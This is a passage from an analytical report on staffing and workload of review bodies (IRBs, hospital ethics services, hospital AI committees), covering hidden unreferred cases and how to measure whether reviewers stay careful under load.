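That article reported a salary survey by IRB Advisor, a trade newsletter for board staff, in which 45 of the 80 comments were about staffing or funding for it. One respondent had "over 300 studies and only 1.25 FTEs", meaning the equivalent of one and a quarter full-time staff. The complaint was much the same eight years later. *Staffing, collaborations top IRB issues* (2014), which covers the newsletter's 2013 survey, found that 56% of respondents reported more work than the year before. Staffing had stayed the same for 74% and fallen for 17%.

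Such surveys are good evidence of strain among the people who answered, but they can't be turned into a staffing ratio, because one person might easily look after three hundred dormant studies but not three hundred active drug trials. PRIM&R's *2025 IRB Administration Workload and Salary Survey* (2025), from a professional association for research oversight staff, asked for most of the missing figures, including numbers of new studies, continuing reviews, amendments, reports of harm and full-time staff. According to PRIM&R's *Annual IRB Workload and Salary Surveys Help You Gain Insight*, members could read the 2015 report free and others had to buy it, so an office that wants a current benchmark may also have to pay.

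Historical comparisons also need care. PRIM&R's *RAND Corporation Report on IRB Demographics and Function* describes a large increase since Bell and colleagues' survey, from 491 boards to 3,411 and from 284,000 reviews to 818,125 active protocols. But the figure of 491 includes only boards that held a particular federal approval and did more than ten initial reviews a year. The Inspector General estimated that there were 3,000 to 5,000 boards in total in 1998, so the number may not have grown. The review and protocol figures aren't directly comparable either, because completed reviews were counted over a year and open protocols at one time.

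There is better evidence of a change in what boards do. *Profile of Institutional Review Board Characteristics* (Berry, Khodyakov and colleagues, 2019), the RAND survey behind that summary, found that many institutions had given their boards extra duties because every study already passed through them. An AI review office is just as convenient a place to add privacy, security or legal checks. Each added check raises the hours per case without changing the number of cases, so the office should remeasure those hours whenever it takes on a new duty.

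A board official quoted in *Ethical, regulatory, and practical barriers to COVID-19 research* said that the number of protocols had risen by about 30% with no extra staff, and that the average turnaround for minimal-risk studies had doubled. If all of that turnaround had been queueing, the waiting-time formula would put the office's utilisation at about 0.54 before the surge and 0.70 after it. Some of the time must have gone on the reviews themselves, which wouldn't have taken twice as long, so the office was probably busier than that. The account fits the theory, but it comes from one official at a time when boards were also learning to meet by video.

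### Comparing turnaround times

Several universities now publish how long their ethics boards take to review submissions. Boston University's *IRB Review Times and User Satisfaction* (2026) covers new studies that reached a final decision in the third quarter of 2026. Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai's *IRB Quarter 1 (Q1) Dashboard* (2025) gives separate times for new studies, renewals and modifications, measured up to the day the decision letter goes out. University of Oregon's *RCS Annual Survey*, which compares 2023 with 2025, gives one average for all submissions at every level of review.

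| Office | Submissions counted | Statistic | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston University | New, full board (9) | Median | 22 |
| Boston University | New, expedited (32) | Median | 5 |
| Boston University | New, exempt (81) | Median | 7 |
| Mount Sinai | New, full board | Median / mean | 71 / 94 |
| Mount Sinai | New, expedited | Median / mean | 47 / 59 |
| Mount Sinai | Modifications, expedited | Median / mean | 8 / 18 |
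| University of Oregon | Everything | Average | 43, later 16 |

The review times from Oregon, Boston and Mount Sinai aren't comparable enough to show that Oregon is faster than Boston, or that Mount Sinai takes three times as long as Boston to do the same work. Oregon's average combines quick amendments with slow new studies. If Mount Sinai handled four expedited modifications for every new full-board study, its average for the two would be about 33 days, although the new studies took 94. An office can therefore lower a combined average by receiving more small cases. Mount Sinai's figures also include the time other research offices spend on the study. Boston's full-board median comes from only nine studies, which took anywhere from 1 to 109 days.

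Older figures suggest that a full-board decision normally takes weeks. Researchers in Bell and colleagues' survey reported a median of 48 days for full-board review and 25 for expedited review. Berry and colleagues' survey, as GAO reports it, found averages from about 25 days at government boards to 44 at university boards. Each study takes few hours of work by comparison, so most of that time must be spent waiting.

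If an office promises applicants an answer within the median review time, about half of cases will take longer than promised. Boston also publishes the time within which it finishes three quarters of its cases. For full-board studies, this is 41 days, nearly twice the median. An AI office could calculate a similar figure for each type of case and tell applicants to expect an answer within that time. A single average over all types would mislead applicants with the hardest cases, who most need to plan ahead.

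Boston's figures also separate time in the board's office from time with the researcher. For full-board cases the medians were 21 days and 1 day, so slow applicants can explain some of the longest waits (one study spent 53 days with the researcher) but not the typical one. Waiting for staff checks or the next meeting may matter more than a lack of members' time. Even at the quietest boards' 14.9 hours per study, nine new studies would need only about 134 hours of work over the whole quarter, although renewals and amendments add to that.

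To find out, an office has to break its own share of the delay into stages. Mount Sinai, for example, separately charts pre-review, waiting for assignment, review, changes required and work after the review.

At Oregon, the drop in turnaround from 43 days to 16 probably reflects some real improvement, since the researchers noticed it. The share satisfied with the speed of service rose from 27% to 90%. University of Oregon's *2025 IRB/RCS Survey Results* reports that respondents also rated the reviews as more conscientious and complete than before. But applicants aren't the people the board protects, and only 57 answered the question about speed in 2025, compared with 144 in 2023. The office credits the happier responses to shorter turnaround, staff training and more outreach, but this doesn't explain what shortened the turnaround. More resources may have helped. In 2023, 43% of respondents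 strongly disagreed that the board had enough resources, compared with 10% in 2025. The office still wants more staff and board members.

### How Berkeley kept its board members

Members of the research ethics board at the University of California, Berkeley, had too little time for the work, and better meeting dates would not have fixed that. In the early 2000s, about two-thirds of them left each year, most often complaining about the workload. Researchers were also unhappy, and the board's decisions were inconsistent.

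Rebecca Armstrong, who directed the office, responded by hiring staff instead of looking for more board members. Over several years the office recruited people with advanced degrees, trained them and authorized them to deal with researchers on the board's behalf. Pre-review had been little more than a check that the forms were complete. By 2006, staff analyzed each study in detail before both expedited and full-board review, so members received studies with many of the problems already resolved or clearly marked.

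Departures fell to one or two members a year. Complaints from researchers also fell, and a federal audit in 2010 had no findings. This is the office's own account, and the office changed its policies, training and staffing together, so nobody can say how much pre-review contributed. It plausibly helped, since the members' main complaint was the workload and pre-review reduced it. An office in this position can gain capacity by taking work away from its scarcest people, without adding more of them.

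The approach works only if the staff stay. Katrina Bramstedt of the Cleveland Clinic told IRB Advisor in 2005 that the previous holder of one post had left after three months, about as long as it takes to train someone. Bramstedt got more money for the job by listing its actual duties. Without similar attention to duties and pay, an AI office that hires junior analysts to relieve its senior reviewers could replace turnover among the reviewers with turnover among the analysts. The office should also check that reviewers still question the analysts' work, because the busiest boards in Bell and colleagues' survey relied heavily on staff, and their members spent very little time on each study.

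### One review for many sites

Another way to save reviewers' time is to stop several boards from reviewing the same study. In Bell and colleagues' survey, 23% of protocols went to more than one board, and researchers spent an average of 16 hours preparing those studies, compared with 11 for the rest. *A Central Institutional Review Board for Multi-Institutional Trials* argues that board members had become disillusioned partly because they spent more and more time on duplicate tasks that added little to patients' safety.

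Under the *single-IRB* model, one board reviews the study for every site, and the other institutions sign agreements to rely on its decision. Since 2018, NIH has expected this for the multi-site studies it funds, and since 2020 a wider federal rule has required it for most HHS-supported research involving more than one institution. *The IRB Reliance Exchange (IREx)* describes a national platform on which an average of 7.2 sites rely on the lead board for each study. If each site would otherwise spend 7.1 hours on a first review, the arrangement could save about 50 hours per study.

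The real saving is smaller because the relying institutions must still negotiate the agreement, track the study and complete their own checks, and some need new staff or software to do so. Raffaela Hart, who helped run a New York review organisation, told IRB Advisor that using an outside board relieves only some of the workload. It may not save time either. In early 2025, Mount Sinai took a median of 35 days to confirm that it would rely on an outside board and 102 days to reach the final letter, compared with 71 days for its own full-board reviews. Multi-site studies may be harder to process, and the 102 days include waiting for the outside board, but researchers at Mount Sinai shouldn't expect an outside review to be quicker.

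Before the 2020 rule, the administrators who would coordinate single review expected less from it than board chairs and members did. Two-thirds of the administrators in Berry and colleagues' survey expected it to make boards less efficient or to make no difference, compared with about a third of chairs and members. *How U.S. research institutions are responding to the single Institutional Review Board*, a separate survey of 107 leading research institutions, found overall support for single review.

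Similarly, if twenty hospitals buy the same diagnostic AI model, one good review could replace twenty partial ones. Each hospital would still have to check how its staff use the model and on which patients, and any fault the shared review missed would reach all twenty.

### Paying for a faster board

Many sponsors of multi-site studies choose an independent board, which belongs to no research institution and charges for its reviews. Independent boards made up 2% of US boards in 2021, but by GAO's count their share of reviews of clinical research on investigational drugs rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021. FDA officials cautioned that the pandemic had disrupted universities and hospitals, and that this may have exaggerated the rise toward the end of that period.

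Independent boards are usually faster than boards attached to institutions. Four independent boards told GAO that they took about a week to begin their review, while three attached boards took between three and eight weeks. From submission to approval, two independent boards reported about 3 weeks and two attached boards about 18. These samples are tiny, but the Inspector General had seen a similar gap in 1998. People whom GAO interviewed attributed the gap to independent boards' more frequent meetings, paid members and larger staffs. University boards also tend to get drawn into improving a study's design, which takes time and may or may not protect participants. An AI office could hold frequent meetings and pay its reviewers without handing its decisions to a company.

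There is much less evidence on cost and quality. NIH lets institutions pay an outside board's fees from their grants, so part of the cost moves from the institution's budget to the funder's. The fee doesn't show whether the whole process became cheaper, because it excludes the work that remains at each site. In 2009, GAO tested quality by sending a protocol for an invented medical device to three independent boards. One approved it and later closed. The test didn't include university boards, so it can't show that independent boards are worse. The largest commercial boards have since declined to let academic researchers watch their meetings or interview their staff.

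The main objection to independent boards is that they earn money from the companies whose studies they judge. A board that refuses too often, or takes too long, may lose the client to a competitor. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Government Watchdog Report Reveals Conflicts of Interest and Flawed Oversight* (2023) argues that private equity has made this worse. Two companies backed by private equity, WCG and Advarra, review about 92% of the investigational drug research that independent boards handle.

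University boards have a conflict of interest too. At one medical centre the Inspector General visited, research brought in about a quarter of the operating budget, nearly $200 million, and some hospitals housed their boards in the offices that sought research money. But a university researcher usually has to accept the local board's decision, while a commercial sponsor can look for a more agreeable reviewer. An AI developer that chooses and pays its own outside auditor could do the same. The Inspector General recommended barring a board's owners from taking part in its reviews, and requiring sponsors to tell each board about any earlier review of the same study. The second rule would be easy to apply to AI auditors, and it would stop a developer from taking a rejected system to another auditor without disclosing the rejection.

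## Finding cases that never reach review: hospital ethics committees

Researchers have to submit their studies to an institutional review board (IRB), so an overloaded board builds up a measurable backlog. But a hospital ethics service hears about a case only when somebody asks for help. If clinicians expect a slow or useless answer, they may stop asking. The service can then have no backlog even when the hospital has many cases it should have heard.

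The same thing can happen to an AI review office that depends on referrals. Suppose the example office's 50 cases a week are only half of the deployments that meet its criteria. Its records would show short waits and spare time whether or not the other 50 existed, but it couldn't keep up if all 100 arrived. Hidden cases also complicate the test of whether reviewers are the limit. If developers stay away because they expect a long wait, a better-staffed office would attract some of the hidden cases and finish more, even though its records show no backlog.

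### How an ethics consultation works

American hospitals developed ethics consultation in the 1970s, according to the Greenwall Foundation's *After 20 Years, Concerns About Hospital Ethics Consultation Services Remain* (2021). A typical request might come from a nurse who thinks treatment is only prolonging a patient's death, while the family wants it to continue.

*Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals*, a national survey by Fox, Danis and colleagues (2021), gives the fullest account of what happens next. In about two-thirds of hospitals a small team usually takes the case. Elsewhere it goes to a single consultant or the full committee. The consultants nearly always read the patient's record and talk to the staff, and at 70% of services they often or always speak to the patient or family. In about half of cases they then set out a range of acceptable options, and in most of the rest they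 recommend a single course of action.

Formal rules rarely stop anyone from requesting an ethics consultation. At every active service in the survey, anyone involved in a case could request one, and only 2.4% of services required the attending physician's permission first. If cases never reach review, the reason must usually be something other than formal rules.

### Growth in the largest hospitals

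Fox and colleagues drew a random sample of 600 general hospitals, deliberately including more of the large ones, and looked for the person most involved in ethics work at each. Between March 2017 and September 2018, 462 hospitals took part, and 372 of them answered the online questionnaire. Sixteen questions closely matched those in a 1999–2000 survey, which allowed a comparison over nearly two decades.

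The estimated number of case consultations rose from about 35,000 to 68,000 a year, but the median hospital ethics service still handled only 3. Almost all the growth came from hospitals with 400 or more beds. The median rose from 12 to about 26 in hospitals with 400 to 499 beds, and from 15 to 32 in larger ones. Nine in ten hospitals have fewer than 400 beds, and 14% of all ethics services had handled no cases in the past year.

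Over the same period, the estimated number of people doing consultations fell from 29,000 to 27,000, and the average caseload rose from 1.2 cases a year to 2.5. That is still a light load, but the average doesn't show how many cases the busiest people handle. In hospitals with 400 or more beds, consultants working alone now handle nearly half of all cases. The share of respondents who thought their service had enough financial support fell from 83% to 56.5%.

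Formal evaluation also declined, from 28.0% of hospitals to 19.1%. The growing workload probably doesn't explain this, since evaluation was most common in the busiest hospitals. About half of major teaching hospitals had a formal process, compared with none of the hospitals under 100 beds. The existing processes were often weak. A quarter of the hospitals that described theirs relied entirely on the consultants discussing their own past cases, and only 7.6% mentioned surveying the people who had taken part. Most services therefore had little way to learn whether clinicians stayed away because earlier consultations had disappointed them.

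These figures depend on one person's memory at each hospital, and the smallest size class included only 16 hospitals with active services. The doubling in national volume is probably real, since it appears in the two largest size classes, but the exact totals are estimates.

### Too few requests or too few staff

The same survey covered hospitals' wider ethics programmes, which also teach staff and review policies. *Health care ethics programs in U.S. Hospitals* (Danis, Fox and colleagues, 2021) reports the results, including 232 people's answers to an open question about their programme's greatest challenge. The table combines these findings with those of Fox and colleagues.

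| Measure | 1–99 beds | 500 or more beds |
|---|---|---|
| Mean case consultations a year | 1.7 | 74.5 |
| Hours a week on all ethics work, everyone combined | 5.6 | 104 |
| Thought financial support for consultation was sufficient | 70.6% | 31.7% |
| Named underuse as the greatest challenge | 50% | 16.5% |
| Named shortages of time, money or staff | 42.9% | 63.3% |

The difference in reported shortages was not statistically significant, but the difference in underuse was. Respondents who complained of underuse said that colleagues didn't know about the service, misunderstood its role, or saw no benefit or need for it. Overload is very unlikely to explain the lack of requests at a hospital with fewer than two cases a year, though it might at larger hospitals. One respondent wrote that "as awareness about our services grows the demand grows too", and that the programme lacked the money to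 meet it.

*The Clinical Ethics Consultation Benchmarking Collaborative Initial Findings* (2024), published in the Catholic Health Association's *Health Care Ethics USA*, covers 330 hospitals that volunteered data for 2021. Those with over 500 beds averaged almost 160 consultations a year, about twice the figure in the earlier national survey. But only 27 hospitals were that large, and hospitals with active services may have been more likely to volunteer. The two projects also covered different years and may have counted different kinds of consultation, so the gap doesn't prove that volume had doubled again.

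Academic medical centres averaged 33 ethics consultations for every 100 beds, while critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural, averaged 2.4. Academic centres treat sicker patients, which must explain part of this fourteenfold gap, but probably not all of it.

The 330 hospitals together had about 66 full-time equivalent posts for 9,759 consultations, or roughly 14 paid hours per consultation. This estimate is crude because paid staff often have other ethics duties and unpaid volunteers do some of the consultations. Still, an AI office whose cases involve interviewing several people and settling disagreements should be cautious about budgeting only 4 hours per case, as the example office does.

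### Does staffing bring out demand?

In a companion paper also titled *Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals* (2021), Fox and Duke used multiple linear regression to identify which hospital features were associated with more consultations. Bed size, academic affiliation and urban or rural location were, mainly because they were associated with differences in staffing. Three variables accounted for most of the effect: the percentage of consultations done by one person, whether the respondent's main role included the word "ethics", and, most of all, the number of full-time ethics staff. Fox and Duke conclude that ethics consultation is "supply-sensitive care", meaning that how much patients receive depends on the capacity to provide it.

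Ethicists may uncover demand that was already there. They attend ward rounds, colleagues get to know them, and people start asking about cases they would otherwise have handled alone. But a hospital might equally hire an ethicist because it was already getting many requests. The regression can't separate these explanations, since it compares hospitals at a single point in time. The share of cases handled by one person could also be a result of high volume, because a busy service can't spare four people for every case.

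Figures from three hospitals suggest that ethics consultations increase with staffing and publicity. Relias Media's *Data Tell the Story of Ethics’ Increasing Workload* reports that North York General Hospital in Toronto had 131 consultations in 2017, when it had a full-time ethicist. After the hospital halved the post, the number fell for two years, then recovered to 102. Consultations rose from 120 in 2011 to 450 in 2013 at Houston Methodist Hospital, and from about 20 in 2017 to 150 a year at Baylor St. Luke's Medical Center. The administrator of the centre that serves these two hospitals attributes the increases to a campaign in which ethicists visited unit meetings, joined rounds and explained what they did.

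Higher demand can also lead to more staff. Thirty consultations about medical assistance in dying helped North York justify a one-year fellowship, and the Houston centre normally gets extra money when a hospital adds a new clinical service. But North York's later recovery in volume was not enough to restore the half-post it had lost. Together, these cases suggest that capacity and visibility bring out hidden demand, though there was no controlled comparison and other things also changed at these hospitals. A specialist quoted in *Many Ethics Services Need Better Information on Volume* likewise expects a newly funded full-time ethicist to lead to "significantly more volume".

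Some of the extra consultations may have been unnecessary, since a new ethicist might attract easy questions. *Growing an ethics consultation service*, a study of one service over two decades, concludes that the service's growth was appropriate because recent cases needed more interventions and a good deal of time. That is the right kind of evidence, although a time-consuming consultation can still be unnecessary. Fox and Duke leave open what level of activity is best. An AI office whose referrals rise after hiring should therefore record how often the additional reviews change a decision.

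Some cases never reach review for reasons that have little to do with staffing. *Ethicists Can Counter Clinicians' Perceptions of Consults as Unhelpful* (Kusterbeck, 2025) reports interviews with 113 clinicians at three academic medical centres, some of whom found ethics committees unhelpful and avoided them. In the Catholic Health Association's *National Organizational Ethics Survey Reveals Insights for Catholic Health Care*, ethicists complained that questions about how their organisations were run reached them late, often because leaders decided so quickly. Faster AI deployment could likewise lead teams to release a system before anyone thinks to refer it.

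### Thin evidence on burnout and turnover

If ethics staff bring in cases, losing those staff could mean that some cases never reach review. Researchers have only recently begun to study how the work affects ethicists. Goff, Michie and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 American ethicists for *The Emotional Impact of Clinical Ethics Work on Clinical Ethicists*. Kusterbeck reports that the ethicists described grief, anger and helplessness, and that several linked frequent exposure to distressing cases to a higher risk of burnout. Many also found the work fulfilling. Some services limited people to two consecutive weeks on call or assigned teams to complex cases, and the ethicists valued this protected time.

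Dahò (2025), in *Emotional Responses in Clinical Ethics Consultation Decision-Making*, surveyed 52 ethics consultants in the United States and ten European countries. Almost 77% had felt negative emotions while deliberating on a case, and 45% reported feelings of inadequacy or remorse. But participants chose which case to describe and may well have picked the ones that troubled them most, so the study can't show how consultants feel in an ordinary week.

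Neither study measured how many ethicists leave. An older survey in Health Care Ethics USA projected that Catholic health care could lose 70.6% of its ethicists within 15 years, or about 8% a year at a steady rate. But the projection was based on how long respondents expected to stay, and many were nearing retirement, so it is weak evidence about burnout. Only 31.4% of respondents said their organisation had a succession plan for their job.

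A departure matters most where one person provides the whole service. Relias Media's *Difficult Cases, Unclear Boundaries Put Ethicists at Risk for Burnout* contrasts Houston Methodist Hospital, where five professors share the consultations, with community hospitals that have one full-time ethicist or only volunteers. The example office would lose a tenth of its capacity if one reviewer left, but a hospital could lose nearly all of its capacity if its only ethicist left. The hospital's records would then show fewer requests rather than a growing backlog.

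### The workload of hospital AI committees

Many hospitals now have a separate committee that approves AI tools. Becker's Hospital Review's *Who gets to say, ‘yes,’ to AI at UCI Health?* describes one in California. Vendors first fill in a long questionnaire about privacy, transparency and bias, and IT staff, data scientists and AI researchers check the answers. Proposals that pass go to the committee, which includes senior doctors and nurses, lawyers, compliance officers and operational leaders.

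Such committees are already falling behind, according to Elion's *New Report Finds Health Systems Overwhelmed by AI Demand* (2025). Elion interviewed leaders at more than 20 prominent American health systems and surveyed committees about their operations. Most systems received four to six submissions a month, but half completed fewer than three decisions. Submissions outnumbered decisions by nearly three to two. At that ratio, a committee that receives five submissions a month would fall about 20 cases further behind each year. Elion sells help with vetting health technology, so it has a commercial interest in finding a backlog.

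It is less clear that the backlog comes from a shortage of staff. Over 75% of the systems had two or fewer full-time people running the programme, and more than 60% called their resources insufficient. But two full-time people work about 320 hours a month, or nearly 100 hours for each of the month's three or so decisions. Perhaps staff need that long to review a tool, test it locally and monitor the ones already in use. The cases may also be waiting for vendors' answers or the next committee meeting.

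Monitoring AI tools already in use could easily become a larger job than reviewing new ones. The American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026) mentions that CommonSpirit, a very large health system, tracks 260 active AI tools. Reviewing each tool once a year would mean about 22 reviews a month, over four times the usual number of new submissions in Elion's survey.

Smaller hospitals may have less to spend on any of this. Advisory Board (2025) describes a Black Book Research survey of 182 hospital leaders, in which large systems allocated a median of 6.8% of their IT quality or safety budgets to AI governance and small hospitals allocated 2.3%. More rigorous data are scarce. *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, a systematic review from June 2026, found 19 proposed frameworks for governing AI, but only six of the source documents for those frameworks came from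 primary studies.

Hospital AI committees also miss cases. Digital Health Insights' *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026) reports that AI products a hospital buys openly go to a committee, but AI features that a vendor switches on inside existing business software do not. With these features, the hospital may never make a decision that would prompt a referral.

Duke's health system has partly dealt with this by recording use from the start. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes Scout, a system in which clinicians can save reusable AI tasks for searching patient records. A clinician can use a personal task without central approval but must check its output every time. Sharing a task with roughly 6 to 20 users requires an evaluation of at least 30 runs, and releasing it across the health system requires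 formal approval and continuing automated checks. Only two tasks had completed the system-wide stage. But Scout logs each use of every task, along with the response and any feedback, so Duke can examine tasks that nobody has submitted for wider approval.

### Checking for unreferred cases

An AI review office can start by checking, for each known incident, whether the deployment met the referral criteria and whether anyone referred it. The list of incidents should come from outside the office, since teams that avoid review may not report their failures to reviewers either. Ann Munro Heesters, who directs a hospital ethics programme, similarly points ethicists to data from patient relations and safety departments in Medical Ethics Advisor's *Ethics Consult Trends Reveal the Best Targets for Education* (2025). *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes a standing group, independent of developers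 and vendors, to review failures of clinical AI, with the authority to assign and track repairs. Its case summaries would be a good source of incidents.

The office can't use incidents as a direct measure of the share of cases it misses. Suppose teams refer half of qualifying deployments, and review halves the chance of an incident. Two-thirds of incidents will then come from unreferred deployments, although these make up only half of the total. The comparison is more useful for finding which teams or types of system the office is missing. The Houston ethicists do this with their own figures. When requests from one intensive care unit fell, they took it as a reason to visit the unit, and they expect more requests whenever a clinical service expands. An AI office could similarly look for teams whose releases have doubled while their referrals have stayed flat.

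To estimate the number of missing cases, the office needs a random sample of unreferred deployments. Suppose the organisation deploys 1,000 changes a week and refers 50. Reviewers examine a random 100 of the other 950 and decide that 5 should have been referred. That suggests about 48 hidden cases a week, which would raise the example office's utilisation from 0.80 to 1.56. Because the sample is small, the true number could be from about 16 to 107.

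Even if none of the 100 sampled changes should have come to review, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, or about 28 hidden cases a week. The office can handle only 12.5 more cases a week, which is 1.3% of the unreferred changes. To be reasonably confident that the rate is no higher than that, reviewers would need to examine about 230 changes and find no missed cases. At 15 minutes each, this would take about 58 hours, or between four and five hours a week for a quarter, which is well within the office's 50 spare hours a week. The sample should come from deployment logs and software inventories, and someone must add AI features that vendors have switched on, or the estimate will omit them.

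Neither method explains why people didn't ask for review, so the office should also ask them. An anonymous survey could ask developers and managers to describe the last case they considered referring but didn't, and what put them off. People can recall a specific recent case more honestly than a general habit. The right remedy depends on the reason. More reviewers may help if people feared a long wait, but won't help if earlier reviews seemed useless or the decision had been made before anyone thought of asking.

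If cases don't reach the office mainly because people have never heard of it, the office can visit teams and explain its work, as the Houston ethicists did. But it should arrange extra capacity first. Houston Methodist's consultations nearly quadrupled in two years, and the example office would reach its limit after a 25% increase.

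## Checking whether reviewers still look carefully under load

A queue can shrink because reviewers are keeping up with the work or because they have started to read less of it. Suppose the example office receives 100 cases a week and the manager insists that the backlog stop growing. Its reviewers can comply by spending just under 2.5 hours on each case instead of 4. The office would then report a stable queue and 100 decisions a week instead of 62.5, and neither figure would give any hint that every case had lost over a third of its review time. (Content moderators can improve their totals in a similar way by picking the quick items.)

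### What reviewers do with less time

The US patent office provides good field evidence that hurried reviewers approve more. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, by Frakes and Wasserman, follows individual examiners through more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. Each promotion to a higher pay grade cuts the hours an examiner gets per application by 10% to 15%, so examiners at the highest grade studied get about half as much time as those at the lowest. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so promoted examiners don't receive easier ones. After allowing for years of experience, Frakes and Wasserman found that halving the time raised the share of applications granted by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points. Examiners with less time also searched less for earlier inventions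 and made fewer of the rejections that take longest to justify.

The European and Japanese patent offices, which apply similar rules and spend more on each application, became less likely to grant patents for the same inventions, which suggests that some of the extra patents granted by senior US examiners were mistakes. US law makes this kind of mistake likely, because an examiner who can't state a reason for refusal has to grant the patent. An AI review office has the same bias toward approval if refusing a case requires a page of reasons and approving it takes one click.

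Reading faster is sometimes the right choice. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging*, a review of radiologists' mistakes, cites an estimate that doubling the reading rate raises the risk of missing something by 25%. Suppose a radiologist misses 20% of tumours at normal speed and 25% at double speed, and 100 scans arrive that each show a tumour. In the time it takes to read 50 scans at normal speed and find 40 tumours, the radiologist could read all 100 at double speed and find 75. Hurrying is much better if the other 50 scans would otherwise go unread, but worse if they could safely wait until tomorrow. The 25% increase is a second-hand figure about medical images, so an AI office shouldn't use it, but the office does need to know how much speed raises its own reviewers' risk of missing something before it can choose a pace.

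### Measuring scrutiny

Comments per case are the easiest sign of scrutiny to count, but they can mislead. A careful reviewer may have nothing to write about a good case, and a long comment thread may contain very little human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 code changes written by AI agents and found that about 61% had no recorded review. AI agents wrote 72% of the comments, and more than a quarter of the human comments were instructions to an agent. The researchers also tried to separate brief approvals such as "LGTM" ("looks good to me") from real review, but merged the two categories because their annotators disagreed so often.

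More discussion doesn't prove that reviewers are looking more carefully. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of discussion on AI-written code than on human-written code. They may have been more careful, or the code may have needed more correction. An office learns more by counting the human comments that led someone to change the case.

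Time is harder to measure because delay has to be separated from inspection. Meta (2022) tracks both for its code reviews, using "Time In Review" for how long a change waits for a reviewer to act and "Eyeball Time" for how long reviewers spend looking at it. The company tries to reduce Time In Review and monitors Eyeball Time for signs that reviewers have begun to approve changes without reading them.

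Reviewers can spend longer looking at code without reading it more closely. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed human-written Python code. The researchers falsely labelled some passages as AI-generated. Participants looked at the labelled passages for up to 60% longer where the code was complex. But their eye jumps stayed about the same length, and shorter jumps are the usual sign of more detailed reading. The experiment didn't measure how many faults people found, so the extra time may still have helped.

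Whether a long run of approvals is suspicious depends on how many cases deserve approval. If 95% do, a perfectly careful reviewer has a 36% chance of approving any given 20 cases in a row. If only 70% do, the chance is less than one in a thousand. An office that wants to flag long runs for a second look therefore has to estimate the share of cases that deserve approval before deciding how long a run to flag.

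A run of approvals can have several causes. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners answer AI agents' permission requests, participants described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. Their approvals didn't necessarily mean they trusted the agent more. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. Those users may have stopped checking each request so they could watch the work as a whole, and an office that looked only at their approvals would miss this.

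A long run of approvals can cause trouble even if every one was correct, because people get worse at spotting things they rarely see. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on X-ray baggage screening, reports that people detect a smaller share of targets when targets appear in 2% of images than when they appear in 50%. People also decide more quickly that nothing is there when targets are rare.

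Planted errors directly test whether reviewers catch mistakes. Many airports use a system called threat image projection, which inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into X-ray images of real bags. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, the system measures screeners' performance and gives them practice and feedback that real threats are too rare to provide.

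Planting errors changes the behaviour it measures. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to search for rare letters on a screen. In one experiment, students found 68.0% of the real targets without planted examples and 75.6% with them. But in another experiment, students got no better at finding a letter that the researchers never planted. Reviewers who regularly see planted password leaks could score well on those and still miss a subtle error in logic. An office should base its planted errors on a wide range of real incidents, and assume that the score overstates how well reviewers catch kinds of faults it has never planted.

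Small numbers are another problem. If the example office plants 20 errors in a quarter and its reviewers find 16, the measured rate is 80%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. Those 20 cases take 80 hours, or about six a week, which the office can afford at its normal load. (Someone must also make sure that no planted error goes into use.)

A slow second reading of some approved cases avoids part of this difficulty, because the second reader looks for real faults. Frakes and Wasserman used the European and Japanese offices in much this way. The second reader should have plenty of time and shouldn't know that a colleague approved the case, since that may influence the result. Second readings take more hours per fault found than planting errors does, because most approved cases should be sound.

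### A company that doubled its output

Software companies keep detailed records of who reviewed what, so they offer the clearest view of how carefully people review as their workload grows. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a target of using AI to double their output, measured as code changes merged per engineer each month, within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 code changes from January 2024 to April 2026.

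The company reached the target in the tenth month. He and colleagues estimated how much of the gain came from AI by comparing the change in each developer's output after they started using it with the change over the same months among developers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by about 46% at the level of use in April 2026. The rest of the doubling reflects company-wide trends that they couldn't tie to any individual's AI use. The exact figure is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt the tools, but reviewers had more work regardless of the cause.

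The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer handled about twice as many changes as before, on average.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a change | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Changes with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
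| Changes with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Changes with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Changes that a human approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The share of silent approvals in the last row stayed about the same because they grew as fast as the total. The median reviewer gave about twice as many silent approvals a month as before and still commented on only about three changes, so most of each reviewer's added load went into approving changes without writing anything.

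Reviewers as a group commented on more code than before, even though the share of changes that received comments fell from 39% to 21%. There were 3.1 times as many changes, so the number with comments rose by about two-thirds. The number that no human reviewed grew much faster, to roughly nine times its earlier level.

The time within which 90% of merged changes were finished peaked at about 66 hours in 2025 and then fell in early 2026. For changes that a human had commented on, the same measure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. The overall figure improved because the company was letting more changes bypass this slower review, including through AI review and automatic approval. A manager who watched only the overall delay would have seen a recovery.

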